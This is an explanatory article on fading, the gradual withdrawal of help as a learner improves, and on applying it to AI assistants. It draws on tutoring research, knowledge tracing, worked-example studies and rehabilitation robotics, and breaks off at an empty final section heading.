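# Fading assistance: using the gradual withdrawal of help in tutoring to limit dependence on AI assistants

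## What is fading, and why apply it to AI assistants?

Fading is the gradual withdrawal of help from a learner who is becoming able to do without it. The idea comes from research on apprenticeship and tutoring, where the helper was a master craftsman, a parent or a teacher, and designers of educational software later adopted it. AI assistants now help people with a great deal of ordinary work, usually giving as much help as the person asks for. Fading assistance is the proposal that an assistant should instead reduce its help as the user improves, so that the user can eventually do more alone.

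For example, an analyst at a retail company might need the same kind of database query every Monday to count, by region, the customers who placed their first order the previous week. The query has to match a table of orders to a table of customers (a "join"), find each customer's earliest order, and count. An AI assistant writes the query and she pastes it in. Six months later, the assistant is down one Monday, or the company has reorganised its data and the old query counts some customers twice without raising an error. Her reports up to that point may look the same whether or not she has learned to write and check the query herself.

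A user's independent performance is what they can do without the assistant, and their assisted performance is what the two produce together. Dependence here means relying on an assistant in a way that leaves independent performance lower than it would otherwise be, or keeps it from growing. Someone who asks an assistant to write a query every week isn't necessarily dependent, since she might be able to write it herself and prefer to save ten minutes. If she could never write queries, she may still be dependent, because the assistant may have kept her from gaining a skill that a different kind of help would have built.

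### Scaffolding, and taking it down

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the word "scaffolding" to the study of teaching. The paper describes a tutor helping children build a wooden pyramid puzzle, and uses "scaffolding" to mean temporary help that lets a child or novice finish a task they could not finish alone. According to *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004), the tutor reduced the child's choices, drew attention to the features of the task that mattered, and demonstrated better solutions. Throughout, the tutor judged how well the child was doing and adjusted the help accordingly.

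The 1976 paper was descriptive, as Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. It is therefore a good source for what scaffolding is, but a weaker one for whether it works. The paper gained much of its standing later, when educators merged it with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve with guidance.

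The name "fading" came a decade later, in Collins, Brown and Newman's *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986), a report that became a widely cited book chapter in 1989. They started from the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a West African tailoring shop. The apprentice first watches the master carry out the whole process (modelling), then attempts it with the master's reminders and help (coaching, which includes scaffolding). Once the apprentice grasps the skill, the master gives only limited hints and corrections while the apprentice practises (fading). Collins and colleagues wanted to apply this sequence to reading, writing and mathematics, where most of the work is mental, so teacher and student cannot watch each other do it.

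Collins and colleagues reproduce a record, taken from work by Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown, of one weak seventh-grade pupil learning to ask questions about a text. On day 1 the pupil cannot form a question about pit vipers, and the teacher eventually supplies the whole sentence for the pupil to repeat. On day 4 the teacher first offers only the opening word, "how", but the pupil still ends up needing the full wording. By day 7 three opening words are enough. On day 11 the pupil asks two good questions without a prompt, and on day 15 another, each time about a passage on a new subject. They chose this record as an illustration, and a single pupil with no comparison cannot show that withdrawing help caused the improvement. But the record does show what fading looks like in practice, and that it can begin with the teacher giving the answer.

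*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (van de Pol and colleagues, 2010), a review of ten years of research, identifies three features of scaffolding: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. Contingency means adjusting help to what the learner has just shown, with more after failure and less after success. Help can therefore rise or fall within a few minutes, whereas fading is the downward trend over weeks. An assistant that gave the analyst a little less help every Monday, however she was doing, would be fading without contingency, and it would leave her with too little help the first time the tables changed. Responsibility passes to her when she decides which tables to join and whether the result looks right, without waiting for the assistant's approval.

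The reviewers found only a few studies that tested whether scaffolding is effective. Those studies suggested that it is, and the reviewers named measurement as the field's main problem. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe an early study of contingency, by Wood and Middleton in 1975, in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the complete assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". This is a correlation across a handful of tutors, who may also have differed in other ways. Showing the complete assembly is close to what the analyst's assistant does every Monday, but nobody asks her to repeat the work herself.

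### How much help, and who can tell?

Any tutor who takes contingency seriously must decide how much help to give. Explaining everything gives the learner no practice at producing the answer, but holding back may leave the learner to flounder, practise a mistake or give up. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the question of when to give information and when to withhold it the assistance dilemma. Their account, as quoted in LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, places it at the centre of the long quarrel between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. They do not expect either side to win, because the best level of help depends on the goal of the instruction and on what the student already knows. The useful work is to find out how it varies with both.

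For the analyst, this means the right amount of help with a query depends on what she already knows. In her first week she may not know what a join is, so a hint about the join condition wouldn't help her. By the twentieth week, the same hint may be more than she needs.

Koedinger and Aleven were writing about intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that follow a learner's work step by step, use it to estimate which parts of the subject the learner has mastered, and choose hints and problems to suit. Such systems worked best in subjects like algebra and geometric proof, where a program can check each step. Pea observed in 2004 that much of the software then described as scaffolding was not scaffolding. The science-inquiry tools he examined had built-in prompts and did not diagnose the individual student, because nobody yet knew how to diagnose work that open-ended. Students chose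 how much support to use, and Pea objected that a student who cannot organise the problem is badly placed to decide which help to take.

A general-purpose assistant has inherited that arrangement. When the analyst asks for a query, she gets one. She could ask for a hint instead, but she would have to know that she needed a hint and want one even when she had work to finish.

Collins and colleagues believed that modelling, coaching and fading "can be formalized and embedded in tomorrow's powerful personal computers". One reason for doing so was that computers could cheaply provide the individual attention apprenticeship needs. That need was why apprenticeship had survived mainly in labour-intensive settings such as tennis coaching and medical training. Perhaps more important, they thought, building such systems would force researchers to spell out what students need to know to become expert,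 and what teachers need to know to diagnose a difficulty or give a useful hint. AI assistants have now made individual attention cheap, but fading did not automatically come with it.

### Doing well now and being able to do it later

How much help AI assistants give matters partly because good work done with help is not a reliable sign of growing skill. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews a large body of experiments that show this. It distinguishes performance, which can be observed during practice or just after it, from learning, the relatively permanent change that lets a person recall or use something much later and in new circumstances. Teachers and learners often confuse the two, but they can move in opposite directions.

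The closest case to this subject is a 1968 experiment on tracking a moving target with a joystick. During practice, another person physically guided some participants' movements but not others'. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group retained the skill no better than people who had only watched. Later studies with levers and two-handed movements found the same reversal, and in one of them, both partial guidance and no guidance led to more lasting learning than full guidance.

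These are motor skills, which are very different from writing a database query. Experiments with words are somewhat closer. In one, participants read a prose passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, those who had practised recall remembered more, although they had recalled only about 70% of the passage during practice. Even a failed attempt can help. When people had to guess the second word of a loosely related pair, such as whale and mammal, they nearly always guessed wrong. Yet after seeing the answer, they remembered it better than people who had only read the pair. If this carries over to harder material, an analyst who tries the join, gets it wrong and then sees the right version should remember more of it than one who sees the right version straight away.

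How far fading carries over to AI assistants is uncertain. Most of the experiments on guidance compare help with no help, and provide little evidence about how quickly to withdraw it. Some of the reversals are also small. In one study of word lists, repeated testing beat repeated study after two days by 25% to 23%. The review does establish that assisted performance is a poor measure of learning. Researchers have now run direct experiments with AI assistants, letting people work with help and then taking it away.

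Asking the learner does not solve the problem, because people mistake ease in the moment for progress. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates judged that studying something in one unbroken stretch teaches more than spreading the study out, but hundreds of experiments have found the opposite. If asked, the analyst might sincerely say that she was learning a lot.

### What training pays for

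Developers shape assistants partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is the reward. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation; for an assistant it is the language model itself, which turns the conversation so far into a next reply. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the algorithm adds up rewards before starting afresh. In the simplest case, training looks for the policy π that makes the expected total as large as possible:

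J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step of the episode, and E means the average over many episodes. The sum does not include anything that happens after T.

Suppose the episode is one Monday's conversation, and the assistant earns a task-completion reward of 1 if the analyst leaves with a working query. One policy writes the query for her and succeeds 98 times in 100. Another leaves the join to her, then checks and corrects her attempt, and succeeds 90 times in 100 because she sometimes gives up. Training will favour the first policy, which earns an average reward of 0.98 compared with 0.90 for the second. This is true even if the second policy would have made her able to write the query alone by July, because the reward covers only Monday's conversation. Even a slight drop in Monday's success rate is enough for training to disfavour the policy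 that teaches her, whether or not the assistant has any tendency to keep her dependent.

The rewards developers actually use are less crude than this. They are often based on human judgements of whole replies, and people may well prefer replies that include an explanation, so some teaching can survive. But the judge sees only the conversation, and the studies of learning give good reason to doubt that anyone can tell from a smooth conversation what the user will remember later.

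Making the episode longer would not solve the problem alone, because what the reward measures has to change too. Over a whole year, an assistant rewarded for each completed query would still earn nothing on the Mondays when the analyst managed without it, and might earn the most if she kept coming back. Designers of educational software know a version of this problem. In *LINK*, a catalogue of interface patterns from 65 learning platforms, Lyon, Pea and colleagues (2026) repeat an old warning that a learner is not just another user, and that optimising only for ease of use can remove the effort from which the person would have learned.

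### The proposal, and two things it is not

The proposal has one part that concerns how the assistant behaves and one that concerns how developers train it. In use, the assistant's help with a given kind of task falls as the user's measured competence at that kind of task rises, and comes back when the user fails. In training, the assistant earns a reward when the user's independent performance improves: an independence reward. If the analyst can write two of ten test queries alone in January and seven of ten in June, her learning gain is five queries in ten. (She may have taken a course in the spring, so the gain is not yet evidence about the assistant.)

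A fading rule and an independence reward can each be used without the other. An engineer could write a fading rule by hand for a model that was never trained with an independence reward. A model trained with independence rewards might learn a way of helping other than fading, if that taught better.

For the analyst, fading might start with the full query and a line-by-line explanation. Once she can say what the join does, the assistant leaves the join condition blank for her to fill in. Later it only names the tables, and later still it only points out the double-counting in the query she has written. If the company reorganises its data and she gets stuck, the assistant goes back to giving a fuller answer.

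Fading differs from refusing to help. A refusal gives novices and experts alike no help, even though the novice cannot do the task without it. A tutor has to provide scaffolding, in Wood, Bruner and Ross's sense, before withdrawing it.

People also confuse fading with answering everything with a question. Fading reduces the amount of help, while answering with questions is a rule about its form, and a question can give full help or none. When the teacher on day 1 asked the struggling pupil "How about, 'Why are the snakes called pit vipers?'", the question contained the entire answer. But an analyst who has written the query correctly for two months, and wants to know whether a column name has changed, gets no help from being asked what she thinks.

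There is also a lot of help that nobody should expect to fade. Pea considers fading part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls support that stays in place distributed intelligence, meaning that the person and the tool accomplish the task together, and he writes that for many activities that depend on computing, "Fading is simply out of the question." The analyst will never count four million orders by hand, and her reliance on the database to count them is not worth worrying about. Writing the query is a less obvious case. It could be a skill she needs to catch the double-counting, or a task she can reasonably leave to a machine for good.

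## How does a tutoring system decide when to withdraw help?

A tutoring system must base its decision to withdraw help on something it can observe. Designers have used several signals: whether the learner succeeded after a hint, how many problems she has worked through, an estimate of whether she knows a skill, and the size of her last error. Help improves most of these signals, so they can overstate what the learner is able to do without it.

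In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn divides a tutoring program into two loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and chooses the next one. The inner loop runs once per step within a problem. It gives feedback and hints, and may update the program's record of what the student knows. So a program can fade its help within a problem, by giving less explicit hints, or between problems, by leaving the student more of the next one to solve.

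### Hint ladders and the contingent shift rule

Many tutoring systems hold a sequence of hints for each step, from vague to explicit. LearnLab's *Hint sequence* describes the usual interface, in which the student asks for help, reads a hint, and can click "Explain more" for the next one, which is usually more specific. The last hint, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer. VanLehn (2008) shows a short sequence from Andes, a physics tutor, with a hint about the goal, then a teaching hint, then the bottom-out hint.

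A ladder does not fade by itself, because the student can start at the top and click to the bottom on every problem. Fading needs a rule that carries something over from one problem to the next. David Wood, one of the authors of the 1976 pyramid study, explained such a rule in a lecture to reading teachers. Wood (2002), in *The Why?*, distinguishes five levels of help. For the analyst whose query counts some customers twice, they might look like this:

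1. A general remark: that total looks high.
2. A specific suggestion: look for customers who appear more than once.
3. The same suggestion, with the line containing the join highlighted.
4. A choice: match the tables on customer number alone, or on customer number and region?
5. A demonstration: the tutor writes the corrected line.

Contingency then means moving between these levels. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, built this into QUADRATIC, an algebra program for 14- and 15-year-olds. After a level 3 hint, the program gave its next hint at level 2 if the pupil made a successful move, or at level 4 if the pupil asked for more help.

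Under this rule, when a learner succeeds with help, the system only tries giving slightly less help next time. If the analyst fixes the join after a level 3 hint, she gets a level 2 hint the next time she is stuck. If that isn't enough, she gets a level 3 hint again within a minute. Wood describes each move a tutor makes as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs.

The rule does not specify when to step in. A human tutor can see whether a silent child is thinking, confused or resting, but a program mostly can't. The commercial tutoring systems that Wood had looked at all waited for a fixed time or number of attempts. QUADRATIC left the decision to the pupil. Among the 42 pupils in the study, those who started with little knowledge learned more if they tended to ask for help, and less if they made many errors. This is only a correlation, but Wood also reports that, in general, children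 who know less are less likely to ask when they are in trouble, so a tutor that waits for requests may serve them worst.

Other students ask for too much help. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes help avoidance, where a student who could benefit from a hint does not ask for one, from help abuse, where a student uses hints to get through problems she could have solved. A student who clicks straight to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, can copy it without working through the earlier hints.

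### Taking steps out of a worked example

Worked-example fading starts with a complete solution for the student to study, then removes solved steps from the problems that follow, whereas a hint ladder starts with an unsolved problem and adds help. *Optimizing Worked-Example Instruction in Electrical Engineering* (Moreno, Reisslein and Ozogul, 2009) defines two orders for removing the steps. In backward fading, the student completes the last step of the first practice problem, the last two steps of the second, and so on until she solves a whole problem. In forward fading, she completes the first step, then the first two, and so on.

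One of their problems connects a 16-ohm speaker and an 8-ohm speaker in parallel to a 6-volt battery, and asks for the total resistance. One solution has three steps, each using the rule that current equals voltage divided by resistance, or the fact that parallel currents add up. Backward fading would go like this:

| Step | Full example | One step removed | Two steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current through each speaker | 6/16 = 0.375 A; 6/8 = 0.75 A | Shown | Shown |
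| Total current | 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 A | Shown | Student solves |
| Total resistance | 6/1.125 = 5.33 ohms | Student solves | Student solves |

In practice, each stage uses a new problem with the same structure, so the student can't copy the missing numbers from the previous one. Forward fading would blank out the speaker currents first. The software would then have to hide the later steps until the student had answered, because "0.375 + 0.75" shows the answer to the previous step.

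The usual argument for fading worked examples comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that a novice searching for a solution has little attention left for learning the method. A worked example removes the search, and fading brings it back one step at a time as the student moves from reading solutions to producing them.

In its basic form, though, this fading is not contingent on the learner's performance, so the second practice problem has two blanks whether or not she filled in the first one correctly. The right speed probably differs between people. In an earlier experiment that Moreno and colleagues describe, students with high prior knowledge did best with fast fading or none, and students with low prior knowledge did best with slow fading. Researchers have also tested fixed schedules against an adaptive version, which removes a step once the learner seems to have mastered it. To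 do this, the system must estimate mastery.

### Estimating whether the learner knows the skill

The classic way to make this estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, from Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*. According to the teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 1*, it is still the most widely used algorithm of its kind at scale. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and keeps a running probability, p, that she does. Each skill has four parameters:

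- the starting value of p
- the slip rate s, the chance that someone who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway
- the guess rate g, the chance that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly
- the learning rate t, the chance that someone who doesn't know it learns it at each opportunity to practise

After each answer, the system first uses Bayes' rule to revise p in the light of what the learner did:

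after a correct answer: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the possibility that she learned the skill from this attempt:

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Suppose the skill is joining two tables without double-counting, and the analyst starts at p = 0.30, with s = 0.10, g = 0.20 and t = 0.15. She writes a correct query without help. The chance that she knew the skill and got it right was 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance that she didn't know it and guessed was 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. So p′ is 0.27/0.41, or 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. Two more correct answers give:

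| Unaided correct answer | p before | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A common threshold for mastery is 0.95, which she crosses with her third answer. A mistake on the third query would have lowered her from 0.93 to 0.68.

This calculation assumes that the analyst worked unaided. A correct answer raises p so quickly because someone who knows the skill is 4.5 times as likely to produce one as someone who doesn't (0.90 against 0.20). After a bottom-out hint, which shows the answer, both are about equally likely to be right, so Bayes' rule leaves p unchanged. If the analyst copies three answers and the system counts them as successes, p rises to 0.99 and the system withdraws help from someone who may have learned nothing. If the system treats the copied answers as no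 evidence but still includes the usual chance of learning each time, p reaches 0.57.

Most systems look only at the first attempt on each item and, as *KT Learning Lab 1* notes, usually treat asking for help as a wrong answer, which would put the student at 0.17. This is crude, because a small hint gives away less than the full answer. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022) describes a later extension of knowledge tracing that explicitly represents help and its role in the student's knowledge and performance.

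How soon a student reaches the mastery threshold also depends on estimated parameters. If the guess rate were 0.40, as it might be when there are only a few plausible answers, three correct answers would take the analyst to 0.91, and she would need a fourth. The standard model also assumes that students don't forget, so if she reaches 0.99 in March and writes no queries until September, the system still has her at 0.99. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) points out that most evaluations fit these models to large existing data sets, and comparatively few examine how well the models work for deciding, from a handful of answers, when a student can stop practising. A fading tutor would use them for that kind of decision.

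### Predicting when to offer help nobody asked for

Knowledge tracing suits problems where each answer is right or wrong and exercises a known skill. It is harder to apply to logic proofs, because a problem can have many correct solutions and a valid step may not help complete the proof. Deep Thought, a logic-proof tutor for university students, offers hints on request, but students tended to avoid asking for them. Maniktala and colleagues therefore built HelpNeed, a predictor that determines before each step whether to offer an unrequested hint.

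The researchers first defined a step that needs help, using its speed and efficiency. A step is slow if it takes longer than 75% of steps. To measure efficiency, they built a network from earlier students' work, in which each node is a partly finished proof and each link is a step that a student took. An algorithm gives finished proofs a large reward and dead ends a large penalty, then works backwards to give every partly finished proof a value. A step is efficient if it leads towards a short solution.

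Steps fall into five kinds, based on how efficient they are and how long they take. Efficient steps need no help, whether they are quick ("expert-like") or slow ("strategic"). A single quick, inefficient step ("opportunistic") needs no help either, because students can learn from guessing and checking. Students need help when they make several quick, inefficient steps in a row ("far off") or spend a long time on an inefficient one ("futile"). The predictor tries to predict these last two kinds, using one classifier when the student's unfinished proof matches something in the logs of 796 earlier students and another when it doesn't. If it predicts either kind, the tutor shows a statement worth deriving next, and the student still has to work out how to derive it.

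In a controlled study, students who received these hints wrote shorter proofs in less time on a later test than students who could only request hints. But the predictor missed more cases of need among the students it was helping. Maniktala and colleagues suspected that the hints were responsible. A student who followed a hint made an efficient step, which looked like an expert's work, so the predictor classified her as needing no more help. They revised the efficiency measure to account for hint use and ran a new study. The students with predicted hints made fewer unproductive steps than the comparison group, finished training about half an hour (around 20%) sooner, and again did better on the test.

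In both studies, the comparison group got hints only on request. The results therefore support offering help when a student is about to get stuck. They are weaker evidence for withholding help at other times, which is what matters for fading.

### Help that decays unless errors bring it back

All these systems reduce help only when some condition is met. Engineers who build robots for physical rehabilitation have tried reducing help by default. The robot's force decays continually and increases again when the patient makes errors. They call this assist-as-needed control, and it is the only mechanism here that its designers derived mathematically from a stated goal.

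Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked with healthy people walking on a treadmill, with a robot attached to one lower leg. To imitate an injury, the robot pushed the leg upwards as it swung forward, with a force of about 6% of body weight, so that people stepped too high. The same robot could help by pulling down. The researchers looked for the assistance A on the next step that makes this cost as small as possible:

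cost = ½(error)² + ½λA²

The error is how far the foot is from its target height, and λ is the price of assistance. The leg behaves roughly like a spring with stiffness K, so a force A lowers the foot by A/K. If the foot would be d centimetres too high without help, the error with help is d − A/K. Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to A to zero gives:

A = Kd / (1 + λK²)

If assistance carries no penalty (λ = 0), the robot removes the whole error. With the paper's values (K = 3 newtons per centimetre and λ = 0.1), it removes about 53% of the error and leaves the rest to the walker.

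The robot still has to predict d. The researchers used a model of how people adapt, in which a walker keeps a fraction h of her muscle force from one step to the next and adjusts it according to her last error. For any given error, the more the robot was helping on the last step, the less the walker was doing herself, and the further off she would be if the help disappeared. Putting this prediction into the formula for A gives:

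next assistance = f × current assistance + g × current error + a term for the impairment

where f = h/(1 + λK²). Earlier measurements had put h at 0.76 on average, so f is 0.76/1.9 = 0.40, and g works out at about 0.78 newtons per centimetre. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, describe a whole family of controllers with the first two terms, and call f the forgetting factor.

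Without the impairment term, if the robot is giving 20 newtons of help and the walker makes no errors, the help falls to 8 newtons on the next step, then to 3.2, 1.3 and 0.5. If her foot is then 5 centimetres too high, the help rises to about 4 newtons. With f = 1, the help would stay at 20 newtons for as long as she made no errors, even if the help was the only reason she made none.

Setting f below 1 doesn't always keep the robot from taking over. Whenever the formula penalizes assistance, it makes f smaller than h, so the robot reduces its force faster than the walker reduces hers. Emken and colleagues tested what happens when f is not smaller than h by setting it to 0.90 for four people. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the upward push, and the walkers learned much less about counteracting it. Fading help too slowly for the learner can apparently fail in the same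 way as not fading it.

With the calculated f, the help fell but never quite reached zero, partly because the robot kept responding to the ordinary variation in people's steps. Once the researchers set it to ignore errors within each walker's normal range, the help faded to zero for all ten participants. They then learned to counteract the push about as well as they had without assistance. The assistance did keep their errors small as they learned, which matters more for a patient who might fall. The researchers acknowledge that it may also slow learning, and that amplifying errors might teach faster where large errors are safe.

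*Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of a related controller on 11 people with weakened arms after a stroke. Each participant followed a moving target from side to side while a robotic brace supported the arm and learned how much force it needed. When the force did not decay, the robot carried nearly the full weight of the arm, even for people who could lift much of it themselves. The researchers call this reduction in people's own effort "slacking". They attribute it to a general tendency of the motor system to save effort, so people may slack without deciding to. When the researchers added decay, the robot's support matched each person's impairment, and average tracking errors stayed under 2 centimetres.

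Judged only by how well the arm followed the target, as a task-completion reward would judge it, the robot without decay was slightly better.

Wolbrecht and colleagues measured effort during the session and did not test whether patients recovered better. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer treat the harm from slacking as a hypothesis, and found little clinical evidence comparing control strategies. They also quote a stroke patient whose question, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?", gives a good reason for not simply withholding help.

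### What a chat assistant can and cannot observe

Each mechanism depends on signals that its designers built the surrounding system to collect. A general chat assistant has some of them.

| Mechanism | What it must observe | What a general chat assistant usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent shift rule | The level of the last hint, and whether the learner then succeeded | Its own last reply, but often not what the user did with it |
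| Worked-example fading | Where the learner is in a series of similar problems | Whatever tasks the user happens to bring |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | First attempts without help, marked right or wrong and sorted by skill | Many requests and few attempts |
| HelpNeed | Each step, its duration, and earlier solutions to the same problem | A question or a finished piece of work, with the steps in between missing |
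| Assist-as-needed control | The size of the error and the amount of help, at every step | No common scale for either |

Developers could fill some of these gaps. An assistant with access to the company's database could run the analyst's query and check the results for duplicates. It could sort her requests by skill and keep a record from one Monday to the next. It could also judge from her next message whether she had used a hint, though that would need a separate rule.

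Even good records of joint work would not show how much the analyst contributed herself. Rehabilitation engineers can try to measure a user's contribution directly. *Assist-as-Needed Control for Upper Limb Rehabilitation* (2026) simulates a controller that estimates how much of a movement the user is producing, separately from how accurate the movement is. With accuracy held constant, the controller cut its help to about 22% of the full amount as the user's estimated participation rose. A chat assistant has no force sensor, and an analyst who pastes in a correct query may have written it herself, found it in last month's report or got it from another assistant.

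Requests are also harder to interpret at work. Students use a tutoring system to practise, so asking for the answer is reasonable evidence that they can't produce it, but the analyst may ask because she has a meeting in ten minutes. Suppose her estimate in the example above has reached 0.99, and she then delegates the query on three Mondays in a row. If the assistant scores each request as a wrong answer, as tutoring systems usually do, the estimate falls to 0.91, then 0.63, then 0.30, where it started. If the assistant ignores the requests, the estimate stays at 0.99 indefinitely, whether or not she can still write the query. The assistant would need to see her try one alone to find out which estimate is closer to the truth.

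## Did withdrawing help make learners more independent?

In several experiments, researchers gave people help, withdrew it in different ways, and then tested them without help. In most, withdrawing help based on how the learner had just performed worked better than withdrawing it on a fixed schedule. There is less evidence that fading works better than leaving the help in place, and some of it suggests the opposite.

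These experiments use transfer tests, which contain problems the learner never had help solving. In near transfer, the new problem has the same solution structure as the practice problems but different numbers or a different story. In far transfer, the structure changes too. For an analyst who has learned to count first-time customers by region, counting them by age group would be near transfer, and finding the customers who stopped ordering after a price rise would be far transfer.

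### Fading worked steps in a geometry tutor

*Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Aleven and colleagues, 2008) describes two experiments, one in a laboratory and one in a school, that compared three versions of a geometry tutor already used in American schools. In the standard version, students solved every step themselves, with hints and feedback. The fixed-fading version started with worked steps and removed them in the same order for everyone. The adaptive version removed a worked step once the student seemed to understand the theorem behind it.

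In all three versions, students had to name the theorem that justified each step, even when the program had already solved the step for them. The adaptive version relied on these explanations to judge what students knew, since the program itself supplied the numbers on worked steps. It used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate how well each student could explain each theorem. It removed worked steps for a theorem when the estimate reached 0.7, and brought them back if it fell below 0.5.

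In the laboratory study, 57 German students, 19 in each of three groups, worked through eleven problems on angles. On a transfer test straight afterwards, the adaptive group averaged 52% and the other two groups 41% each. A week later, the adaptive group averaged 49% and the other two 38% each.

Fixed fading did not improve on the standard tutor here, although two earlier studies that Salden and colleagues cite found that it improved transfer and saved time. The adaptive and fixed versions differed only in the last five of the eleven problems, so the gap of eleven percentage points between them is surprisingly large.

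Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the laboratory study in *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving*. They report that the adaptive group outperformed the other two groups combined by d = 0.49 immediately and d = 0.59 after a week, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They describe both differences as significant at the 5% level, but the immediate one (t = 1.74 with 54 degrees of freedom) is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives p of about 0.09. The delayed difference (t = 2.04 with 49 degrees of freedom) is just significant in a two-sided test, with p of about 0.047.

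The 2008 paper reports stronger results for the same comparison, and by its analysis both are statistically significant in a two-sided test. The delayed effect is therefore the better supported of the two. Neither result comes from comparing adaptive fading with fixed fading alone.

The classroom results were only partly consistent with this. Fifty-one students at a vocational school near Pittsburgh used the tutor for two hours a week over three weeks. All three versions gave students extra problems until the program rated each skill as mastered. The groups did equally well on the test straight afterwards. Three weeks later, the adaptive group averaged 12.8 points, compared with 8.7 for the other two groups combined. The paper reports two statistical tests of this difference, one not significant (p = 0.11) and the other significant.

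The adaptive-fading group scored higher than the standard-tutor group on the delayed test (12.8 against 8.1, d = 0.91), but it did not beat the fixed-fading group. Only 20 of the 51 students took all three tests, and the analysis of the delayed test used 35. Salden and colleagues suggest that the fixed schedule may already have been close to the best one, since students in the two fading groups saw similar numbers of worked steps.

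Otieno and colleagues found that students' wrong explanations while using the tutor predicted later scores better than their wrong numbers did, which may be a more useful result for designers. Wrong explanations had a correlation of −0.65 with near-transfer scores straight afterwards and −0.49 with far-transfer scores a week later. For wrong numbers, the correlations were −0.34 and −0.12. The comparison slightly disadvantages wrong numbers as a predictor, because the program had supplied some of the numbers in the two fading groups. But it suggests that an assistant could learn something about the analyst's understanding by asking why the query matches the tables on customer number, even if the assistant wrote the query itself.

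### Letting errors set the pace

Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) found a clearer advantage for adaptive fading. They taught 65 first-year high school students to find the total resistance of a parallel circuit, using the three steps of the speaker problem described earlier. Students in the static group had one more step to solve after every second problem, regardless of how well they were doing. In the adaptive group, a student got an extra step only after correctly solving all the steps assigned to her. If she got a step wrong, the next problem showed that step worked out again. Both groups had at most eight problems and 20 minutes.

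On near-transfer problems, the adaptive group averaged 95 and the static group 87. Nearly all of the difference came from students with lower school grades, who averaged 95 with adaptive fading and 77 with static fading. Students with higher grades scored about 95 either way, perhaps because the problems were too easy to show a difference. The adaptive group also did better on far-transfer problems, averaging 20 to the static group's 7, but most of these problems were too hard for students in both groups.

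The adaptive group saw fewer worked steps and spent about two minutes less on practice, so the advantage didn't come from extra teaching. But Reisslein and colleagues gave the test in the same session, too soon to show whether the advantage lasts.

The study closest to the analyst's situation took place at a financial services company. *The consequences of fading instructional guidance on delayed performance* (Kissane, Sweller and colleagues, 2008) compared three ways of training employees: gradual fading, full examples each followed by a full problem, and problem solving alone. The fading group consistently did best, and its advantage was larger, and statistically significant, on the delayed and transfer tests. One would expect this pattern if fading builds lasting skill.

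*Does working memory moderate the effect of fading on math performance?* reports an experiment with 114 sixth-graders who did geometry homework online. The researchers randomly assigned them to fading, fading with prompts to explain each step, worked examples with the same prompts, or problem solving alone. Scores on the final test differed between the groups, and fading had the largest effect sizes from the first test to the last. These effect sizes compare each group with its own starting point, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between fading and one of the alternatives. The benefit of fading depended on students' prior knowledge but not on their working memory.

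### When guidance gets in the way

How much guidance helps often depends on what learners already know, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. Guidance that helps novices becomes less useful as they learn, and can eventually make them do worse than they would with less guidance. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reviewed the evidence for it in 2003.

The usual explanation again comes from cognitive load theory. A worked solution saves a novice from searching for a method, but someone who already has a method must read the solution and reconcile it with what she knows, which takes effort and teaches her little. Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from people's own ratings of how hard a task felt, and other researchers prefer explanations based on motivation. The effect itself has appeared with many kinds of instruction.

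This is a reason to fade help that has nothing to do with dependence. The line-by-line explanation that the analyst needed in January may be slowing her down by June, even if she could work well without it.

The effect may also explain why fixed schedules give disappointing results, since no single pace suits everyone. In the circuit experiment, the fixed schedule seems to have moved too fast for students with lower grades, who also rated it less useful than students with higher grades did.

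### Is fading better than constant help?

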